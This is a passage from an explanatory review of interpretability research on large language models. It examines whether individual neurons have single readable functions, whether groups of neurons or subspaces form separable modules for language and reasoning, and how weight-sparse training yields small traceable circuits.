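Cammarata goes further and argues that the best-known evidence for polysemantic neurons was wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company behind VPD, and helped establish the older view. The essay is informal and is presented as a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

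A stronger argument concerns a 2020 circuit in the same model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. If the network had stored the car feature there in superposition, some later neuron should have recombined the dog neurons to recover it, but Cammarata reports that nothing reads that combination.

The essay also describes retraining the image model, whose last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. With the same size and training data, but with newer architectural changes that help deep layers learn, 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but still did not mix unrelated things. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the mixing in the original model, although language models have far more to represent.

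Cammarata's main idea about language models is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one job during training and later gains related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

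Those figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. Cammarata's Titanic neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one topic or three. People are good at finding connections after the fact, so calling topics "related" means little unless the connection predicts something new. Two jobs also aren't separable just because they share a history. Deleting the "iy" neuron to remove its effect on spelling would also remove its contribution to "do it yourself".

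Ait Hou and Hwa provide independent evidence that researchers have overcounted polysemantic neurons, but it supports a smaller correction. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activity was more similar for the same word with two meanings than for two words with the same meaning. A neuron that responds to both a lender and a riverside may therefore just be detecting the word "bank". Adjusting for such neurons reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers. The adjustment is deliberately conservative, but it leaves most flagged neurons unexplained.

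One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, which could be true even if most neurons had readable descriptions.

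### Three tests on a large model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, is a more systematic study. It uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For every token, a router in each layer selects a few experts that together have 4,096 neurons, and a further shared expert is always active.

They began by testing how many neurons the model needs. On each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. Loss rose by 2.9%. An original loss of 2.00 nats, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would give the correct token about 6% less probability on a typical prediction.

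Late in training, a small change in loss can represent a lot of learning, as it did in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Loss on existing text can also understate the harm to long generated answers, because each error feeds into the next step.

Tigges and colleagues investigated how many functions a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output. They then grouped its activations by these circuits and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping activations by circuit is a better criterion than the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron.

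Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

| What the description had to do | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron is active in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulate the neuron's activity token by token | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it | The most damage that could be restored |
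| Guide the writing of text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than any found in ordinary text | A collection of 10 billion tokens |

Random text makes the prediction test fairly easy. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a random one, but might not know whether the neuron also responds to Utah. When a neuron is rarely active, even an accurate judge can raise many false alarms. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron is active in one passage in 1,000. Only about 2% of the passages the judge flags would then activate the neuron.

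The simulation test is harder because the simulated activations have to replace the neuron's real ones inside the model. Its 73% is a share of the restorable increase in loss, not of the whole increase. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this is restorable, a 73% recovery is 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The simulation also covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and that descriptions capture stronger activations more precisely. They also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

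### Checks from outside Goodfire

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells interpretability products, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company has discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, whose chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's stake makes independent tests more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

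The most direct check so far comes from a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons nevertheless rose:

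| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept also understates the share of active neurons needed, because they left out the shared expert. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. But inneratom-ai had not checked for this effect in the model that Goodfire used.

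A model can need 286,000 neurons per token even though Arora and colleagues found circuits of only 200. Their experiment tested the choice between "have" and "has", which is a small part of a prediction, and it kept the other neurons at their averages instead of setting them to zero. Explaining everything a model does on a token means dealing with the larger number, so interpretable neurons help with this only if software can do most of the interpretation.

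Another gap is the choice of test text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation is most useful where the model's behaviour is unfamiliar, and that we should learn more from it than from reading the prompt. It proposes testing explanations on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on attempts to bypass the model's safety training. A description that works on ordinary text could easily fail on these, just as HeadVis showed that descriptions based on chosen examples can fail on ordinary text.

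Support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it seem polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John". Its automatic description covers only when the neuron is active and does not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

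This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add one concept with its positive pole and an unrelated one with its negative pole. But it suggests that many neurons have a consistent output even when their inputs look unrelated. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure itself by labelling neurons.

Neurons may not be the right basic unit for analyzing a model, even if most of them are interpretable. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes that a basic unit should reproduce the model's internal activity accurately and remain stable when the text changes. It finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both requirements.

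### Readable neurons and modules

A neuron with one clear function could still fail the test for a module, because the model might perform that function without it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can follow how the model recalls it, but no single neuron stores it.

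Other neurons are not modular because many of the model's functions depend on them. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) describes a small set of neurons that give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Deleting them severely degrades the whole model.

Groups of neurons come closer to a double dissociation. For each of 53 ambiguous words, Ait Hou and Hwa selected 142 GPT-2 neurons that respond to one sense and 142 that respond to the other. They ablated each group by replacing its activations with averages, then measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Ablating the first group raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with the first sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the second. Ablating the second group raised it by 0.10 on first-sense sentences and by 2.62 on second-sense sentences. However, ablating random neurons lowered perplexity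 by 0.64 on first-sense sentences and by 0.32 on second-sense sentences, so only the second group's effect on its own sense is clearly larger than the effect of ablating random neurons.

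## Groups of neurons and directions that serve one kind of task

The GPT-2 neurons that respond to one sense of a word form a very small module at most. Someone inspecting a model would rather know whether it has separable machinery for grammar, arithmetic or reasoning about people. Researchers have looked for it in sets of neurons, mostly in the MLP layers, and in subspaces, whose directions need not line up with neurons.

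### How researchers pick out a group

The methods differ in what the researcher has to supply:

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | A network's weights, or its activity on some inputs | Groups of neurons with dense connections or similar activity |
| Learned masks | Examples of one task | The weights that the task needs |
| MoEfication | The weights of an MLP layer | Equal-sized groups of neurons |
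| Selective pruning | Specialised text and general text | The neurons most particular to the specialised text |
| Joint discovery | Activity on varied text, and the number of groups wanted | Groups of neurons, each paired with a group of texts |

Clustering neurons requires no prior idea of what the functions are. Csordás and colleagues describe two early approaches. Filan and colleagues looked for groups of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest, while Watanabe grouped neurons by their activity. Both found some modular structure in ordinary networks. But such groups need not correspond to functions, as Béna and Goodman showed for groups based on connections. Neurons can also simply pass results along, so two functions can send their results through the same neurons but compute them with different weights.

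Csordás and colleagues therefore searched for weights instead of neurons. They froze a trained network and gave each weight $w_i$ a switch $b_i$, which is 1 with probability $\sigma(l_i)$ and 0 otherwise. They then adjusted the numbers $l_i$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}(b_1 w_1,\, b_2 w_2,\, \ldots) + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The task loss keeps the weights that the task needs switched on, and the penalty switches off the others. The mask has to be all-or-nothing, because one that could rescale weights might create a new function instead of revealing an existing one.

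The masks showed that networks tend to give different functions separate weights but don't reuse weights when the same function comes up twice, as in the network that learned addition twice. How many weights two tasks shared depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they involved the same operation.

A mask can isolate the weights a network uses for a task without isolating a general rule. Csordás and colleagues trained a small transformer on every kind of command in a task that involved translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They then learned a mask from examples in which one command, such as "jump", never appeared in combination with others. Those examples still illustrated all the rules for combining commands, but the masked network did badly on the missing combinations. The full network had evidently stored some combinations in weights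 of their own.

### Groups inside an ordinary MLP layer

A mixture-of-experts model has separate groups of neurons by design. MoEfication is a method for finding similar groups in a model built without them, usually by clustering neurons with similar input weights, since these tend to be active together. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) applied it to T5, a Google language model, without changing its weights or computations.

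They tested each neuron on 576 narrow abilities: 529 on telling apart two senses of a word, 39 on recognising true facts of a certain kind, and eight on classification tasks such as judging sentiment. A neuron scored well if its strongest activation in a passage predicted the right label. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the top 1% of neurons for each ability were concentrated in particular groups:

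| Kind of ability | Groups with an unusual concentration | Same test with random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Classification tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% |

Random groups did fairly well on word senses because the same neurons often scored highly for many words. The contrast with random groups is much clearer for facts and classification tasks.

When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the most relevant tenth of the groups in T5's last four layers, about 3% of all its groups, accuracy on classification tasks fell to chance. When they disturbed more neurons, disturbing whole groups reduced accuracy more than disturbing the same number of top-scoring neurons, which suggests that the neurons in a group work together. The experiment measured only classification tasks, so the model might also have lost its grammar and knowledge of facts. The result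 therefore shows that the model needs these groups for classification, but not that the groups serve only classification.

They also pre-trained a T5 model from scratch to see when the groups acquired their roles. The ranking of groups by ability had largely settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75% to settle. Random groups settled more slowly than the real ones, so averaging over many neurons doesn't fully explain why the groups settled before individual neurons.

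Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, tested separability more directly. Their method, selective pruning, compares each neuron's average activity on specialised text with its activity on general text, then removes the most specialised neurons until accuracy on the specialised text drops by a chosen amount. They aimed for a 20% drop in Mistral 7B, an open language model. These are two of their results, as shares of the original accuracy at predicting the next token:

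| Neurons removed | Accuracy on GitHub code | Accuracy on biology |
|---|---|---|
| Those for GitHub code | 79% | 100% |
| Those for biology | 99% | 78% |

This is a clean double dissociation between two subjects. Related subjects were harder to separate. Removing the neurons for full-text biomedical papers left the model with only 65% of its original accuracy on professional medicine questions. Other effects made little sense. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, a far larger drop than removing the neurons selected for those proceedings caused.

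Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in a copy of Mistral with random weights. The sets for different kinds of text overlapped in a similar pattern to those in the trained model, although most of the overlaps were lower after training. An untrained model has no learned abilities, so some of the pattern must come from the texts and the architecture. Overlap between sets of neurons is therefore weak evidence of learned modules without a comparison to an untrained or less capable model.

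All these methods except clustering and MoEfication require the researcher to name the functions in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted neurons and texts together without labels. They assigned every neuron and every text to exactly one of $K$ modules so as to maximise

$$\xi \times \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

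where $\xi$ is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module, and $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of neurons and texts in module $k$. The fraction discourages lopsided solutions. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two equal modules give it a value of 2,500, while a split of 99 and 1 on both sides gives only 2. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the module that raises the score most, does the same for texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

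In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the modules corresponded to recognisable subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module for algorithmic programming at $K=10$ was replaced at $K=20$ by separate modules for debugging and system programming. A simple classifier given only the average activity of 15 modules in the largest model identified a text's category 82% of the time, compared with 79% when the modules came from a standard clustering method.

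Yu and colleagues did not test the modules by ablation. The modules share no neurons because the method puts each neuron in at most one module, and the researcher chooses the number of modules. The results show that activity differs by subject and that a few averages can summarise the differences, which is a form of selectivity.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues combined a causal measure with a much wider range of tasks. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, on 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers:

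| Domain | Tasks | Example of a change between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The keys" becomes "The key", so the verb changes |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 becomes 130 − 129 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A torch shines on a steel blade instead of charcoal |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali loses a competition instead of winning it |

Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron's activation contributed to choosing the right answer over the wrong one. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons, which was 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks' sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set.

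The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set has 1,000 neurons, sharing 230 gives $230/1{,}770 = 13\%$, and sharing 58 gives $58/1{,}942 = 3\%$. Two tasks in the same domain therefore differ, on average, in more than three quarters of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains also share far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 1,000 from a million neurons would have about one in common, an overlap of 0.05%.

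When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap alone, the clusters came close to matching the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. All six models showed the same pattern, despite differences in size and design.

To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers ran the model on one task while disturbing the neurons they had selected for another. They set those neurons to the values they would have on the other prompt in the pair. A model calculating 132 − 129, for example, would receive values from 130 − 129 in the neurons for solving equations. Over 2,070 combinations, this lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not:

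| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Conversely, disturbing neurons from other domains did little harm to language tasks (0.4 points) or formal reasoning (1.9 points). Together, these results show a relative double dissociation between each of the two domains and the rest. Physical reasoning also showed this dissociation, but less clearly.

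Social reasoning did not clearly pass. Disrupting its neurons damaged other social tasks four times as much as the remaining tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Comparing how much social tasks were damaged by disrupting social neurons and by disrupting other neurons gave an even weaker result (p = 0.15). Social tasks did share significantly more neurons with each other than with other tasks, but this evidence is too weak to call those neurons a module for understanding people.

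### How separate are the domains?

The loss of 25.9 points overstates how much the models need these neurons. The disturbance gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, which is worse than giving it no evidence. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Han and colleagues also tried replacing the neurons' activations with averages or zeros. These are the losses on other tasks in the same domain:

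| Domain | Values from the other prompt | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

The damage was much smaller but still selective, with losses of at most 0.7 points in other domains. The model could do most of each task without the neurons that the task shares with a neighbouring one. A task may depend more on its own top neurons, which Han and colleagues left out of the comparison because damaging them would prove little about domains.

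Disturbing more neurons does more damage, but less selectively. Disturbing the top 0.05% of neurons in the same Qwen model caused losses of 15.0 points within domains and 1.2 across them, while disturbing the top 5% caused losses of 43.0 and 16.6. Overlap also becomes less selective when more neurons are included. Among the top 5%, it averaged 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them over all six models. The domains seem to have a specialised core that gradually merges with neurons many tasks use, with no obvious boundary where a module would end.

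Similar wording within a domain could produce some of the overlap, since social tasks mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues checked this by clustering the tasks by prompt similarity. The best similarity measure, which used a separate model of sentence meaning, scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, half the score of neuron overlap. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than expected from the similarity of their prompts.

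GPT-2 small was another control. It can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks, so if the four-way division appeared there too, it could hardly reflect reasoning. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. The language tasks accounted for most of this, and without them the ratio fell to 1.6, on the border of statistical significance.

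Han and colleagues conclude that the modular organisation depends on a model's ability to do the tasks. The GPT-2 control only partly supports this, because the effect was weaker but still present. GPT-2 is also so small that 0.1% of its MLP neurons is 37 neurons, which makes overlaps hard to measure. A large model from early in its training, before it could reason, would be a better comparison.

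Another possible explanation is the form of the answer. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, where some neurons may help to produce a digit or an emotion word without taking part in the reasoning. This is plausible because Csordás and colleagues found that sharing follows inputs and outputs. But it is unlikely to explain everything. The formal domain includes sums in numerals, sums in words, logic puzzles and programs that return the name of a fruit, yet mathematics and code still shared more neurons with each other than with physical reasoning.

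### Comparisons with brain networks

In people, one set of brain regions handles language and another, the multiple-demand network, takes part in mathematics, logic and understanding computer code. Researchers associate a third network with reasoning about other minds and a fourth with reasoning about physical objects. Han and colleagues argue that finding a similar division in language models is evidence about why brains have it. One theory holds that specialised regions save energy because only a few neurons need to be active at once. Transformers are trained to predict text with no penalty for using many neurons, so saving energy can't be the only reason for specialisation.

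They suggest that the reason is interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once, and these computations could corrupt one another if they shared neurons. Shared neurons could also cause problems during learning, since an update that improves one skill can damage another that uses the same weights. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments can't test it because they didn't vary the amount of interference.

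The models' four domains also resemble the brain's networks less closely than they appear to. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains based on general knowledge of the brain networks, and nobody has measured brain activity during many of these tasks. The brain's networks occupy different places, but the models' domains use different neurons concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Only the language neurons are also common in early layers.

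Earlier comparisons with the brain had less clear results. Han and colleagues report that AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) adapted a neuroscience test that selects neurons by comparing their activity under two conditions. The test found neurons that language tasks depended on, but gave mixed results for reasoning. One possible reason is that it selects neurons for their activity, while attribution patching selects them for their estimated effect on the answer.

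In 2026, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared the circuits for grammar and word meaning with those for reasoning and factual knowledge, and found only some separation. Han and colleagues point out that this comparison groups several kinds of reasoning together, although the brain seems to handle them separately. If models do too, the grouping could obscure how separate the circuits are. These results fit a relative separation of language from reasoning better than a strict one.

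### Modules that lie along directions

Functions might also be separate without having separate neurons. Saha and colleagues look for this by transforming a network's activation vector $h$ and splitting the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

Block $z_A$ should serve function A, $z_B$ should serve function B, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ holds whatever is left. The kind of matrix they allow for $Q$ defines three levels of modularity:

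- **Neurons.** $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so A and B must use different ones.
- **Rotated subspaces.** $Q$ may rotate the space, so A and B can share neurons but must use directions at right angles.
- **Linear subspaces.** $Q$ may also stretch and skew the space within limits, so the directions can meet at other angles.

The levels are nested, because reordering is a special case of rotation, and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map. The last level can matter when quantities are stored along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose two neurons store a quantity $a$ along $(1,0)$ and a quantity $b$ along $(1,1)$, so their activations are $h_1 = a+b$ and $h_2 = b$. No rotation can align the axes with both directions, since they are 45 degrees apart. But the linear map that computes $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2$ recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly, and an experimenter can then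 remove either one alone.

To score a decomposition, Saha and colleagues remove each block in turn and measure accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index is

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(\delta_A, \delta_B),\; 0\big)$$

where $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the intended losses on each task and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the unintended ones. If the intended losses are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended ones are 10 and 5, the index is $0.50 - 0.10 = 0.40$. A high score requires both removals to work and neither to do much collateral damage.

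They applied this to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step through a single hidden state. The hidden state in these networks had 256 neurons. One set of networks learned 11 tasks. Two of these, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, have little in common. Other networks received noisy information about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a signal specified.

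| Activation function and tasks | Neurons | Rotated subspaces | Linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, pointing away and comparing | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, pointing away and comparing | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |

The tanh networks look entirely non-modular if one examines only their neurons, but they have functions that an experimenter can disrupt separately. The softplus networks are modular even at the level of neurons. Softplus, like the activation functions in most transformers' MLP layers, is close to zero for negative inputs, while tanh can be strongly positive or negative. This difference might help explain why Han and colleagues found specialised MLP neurons, although small recurrent networks are very different from transformers.

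The motion and colour networks also show that a direction can carry information that the network doesn't depend on. Saha and colleagues found a single direction that accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace instead cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%.

### Syntax and meaning in language models

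Saha and colleagues looked for one subspace for syntax and another for meaning in three language models, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They trained $Q$ on sentences paired with a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning, and with a sentence that keeps the grammatical structure but changes the words. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting" share a structure.

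They tested the result by retrieval. Given a new sentence, the syntax subspace should place sentences with the same structure nearby, and the meaning subspace should do the same for paraphrases. The score for syntax is

$$S_{\text{syntax}} = \frac{r_{\text{syntax}} - r_{\text{meaning}}}{r_{\text{syntax}}}$$

where each $r$ is how often that subspace retrieves the sentence with the matching structure. The score for meaning works the same way with paraphrases. For the single nearest sentence, the scores were:

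| Model | Test | Neurons | Rotated subspaces | Linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410M | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

A score of 0.94 means searching the meaning subspace finds a sentence with the right structure only 6% as often as searching the syntax subspace. The syntax result is more impressive because sentences with the same structure shared few words, while paraphrases often repeat words.

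Saha and colleagues' abstract describes syntax and meaning as dissociating under ablation, but they did not ablate either subspace in a language model. Their result comes only from retrieval and shows that the two kinds of information are separable, which is a weaker claim than that the model processes them separately. The distinction matters because a direction can carry information without affecting behaviour, as the direction that predicted motion did.

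The low scores for neurons don't contradict Han and colleagues' findings either. Saha and colleagues used a layer's overall representation, averaged over the tokens in the sentence, whereas Han and colleagues examined the hidden neurons inside the MLP layers. Functions are less likely to line up with the coordinates of a layer's overall representation, or of an MLP layer's output, than with hidden neurons.

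When people read sentences, the meaning subspace predicted activity in the brain's language regions better than the syntax subspace did. The original representation, which contains both kinds of information, predicted it best. This matches earlier brain scans that showed no reliable separation of syntax from word meaning within those regions.

### Can a flexible search invent modules?

A search that can stretch and skew the space has many more ways to succeed than one that can only reorder neurons. The three levels are nested, so the best possible score can never fall from one level to the next. Saha and colleagues also started their more flexible searches from simpler solutions and kept the best version found during training. The rise from 0.00 to 0.47 in tanh networks therefore needs a further check of whether the same search fails when there is nothing to find.

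The linear search did fail in several such cases. Two pairs of tasks in the recurrent networks, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, relied on much of the same computation. The search scored no more than 0.05 on these pairs, even with the most favourable settings. In the motion and colour networks, it scored 0.26 on average with the true labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored about 0.001, so removing an arbitrary subspace of that kind doesn't produce selective damage.

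Saha and colleagues ran similar checks on a vision model, where they had separated an image's content from its artistic style. When they used random labels, the scores fell to chance. The method also failed to separate an image's content from which digit it showed. This failure was expected, because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the digit. These checks make it unlikely that the method would find a division between whichever two functions a researcher names, even where none exists.

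But a search can find real structure that the model doesn't use. Suppose syntax affects one direction by only 0.001, while other directions vary by 10. A linear map that stretches the syntax direction 10,000 times more than the others makes them all vary equally, and retrieval from it could then work very well. The later layers of the original model receive the unstretched signal, which may be too faint to affect their output. Some of the maps for the vision model had stretching ratios near 10,000, though most had much lower ones and the separation didn't depend on extreme values.

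Ablation rules this out for the recurrent networks, since removing the subspaces changed what the networks did. Saha and colleagues name similar behavioural tests as a next step for vision and language models. Han and colleagues' prompts would suit these tests. If the syntax subspace is a module, removing it should make the model more likely to continue "The keys" with "is", but the model should still correctly complete a prompt about charcoal absorbing light.

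## Training a transformer so that its parts stay separate

Most of the models in which researchers have looked for modules come from ordinary training, which has no direct reward for dividing work up neatly. Training lowers the prediction loss, and the loss depends only on the model's outputs. Attention heads show how much this leaves open. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $R$,

$$W_O W_V = (W_O R^{-1})(R\,W_V)$$

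so changing a head's two matrices in this way leaves its output exactly the same. One choice of $R$ might give each of the head's 64 internal numbers a clear meaning and another might scramble them, with no difference in the loss. MLP neurons are less interchangeable because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but the loss is still the same whether a function uses one neuron or twenty.

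Learning can produce some modularity even when the training isn't designed to. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that when small networks were trained on random data they couldn't learn, their connections did not become more clustered, even after long training. It concludes that modularity is a by-product of learning or memorising. To get more modularity than this, researchers have to change how they train the model.

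### Forcing most weights to zero

The most direct change is to limit the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so spreading one concept over many neurons wastes scarce connections.

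The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when everything outside the circuit was held at its average. At that loss, the model gives the right token a probability of about 86% on a typical prompt. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same overall prediction loss. Deleting a circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the circuit's task.

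One of these circuits closes a string of text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Suppose the opening mark has an attention score of 8 and 20 other tokens have a score of 0. The opening mark then gets

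$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+20} \approx 0.993$$

of the attention, and if the second neuron's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes about 0.99 or −0.99. The sign determines which mark the model predicts. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

The string-closing circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections that its main parts have to the rest of the network. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The circuit is necessary and sufficient for closing strings, but calling it a module would require showing that deleting it does not impair performance on other tasks.

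Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.1 over 20. If the threshold is 0.15, the model should treat the longer list as if it weren't nested. The model did close long nested lists with a single bracket, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the researchers' account of the circuit than its small size, because they predicted the failure from the mechanism. It also suggests that the dense models count brackets in a similar way.

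*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On more complex tasks, the models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also had other functions.

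Sparsity can also apply to attention patterns. Barez and colleagues list attention-sparse training alongside weight-sparse training among the ways to build interpretability into a model. If each head attends to only a few positions, there are fewer routes to trace on any prompt. Developers could add this restriction by training a finished model further instead of starting again. But the restriction only limits where a head attends on one prompt, so a head that always attends to a single token could still have unrelated functions in different kinds of text.

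### Does sparsity cause modularity?

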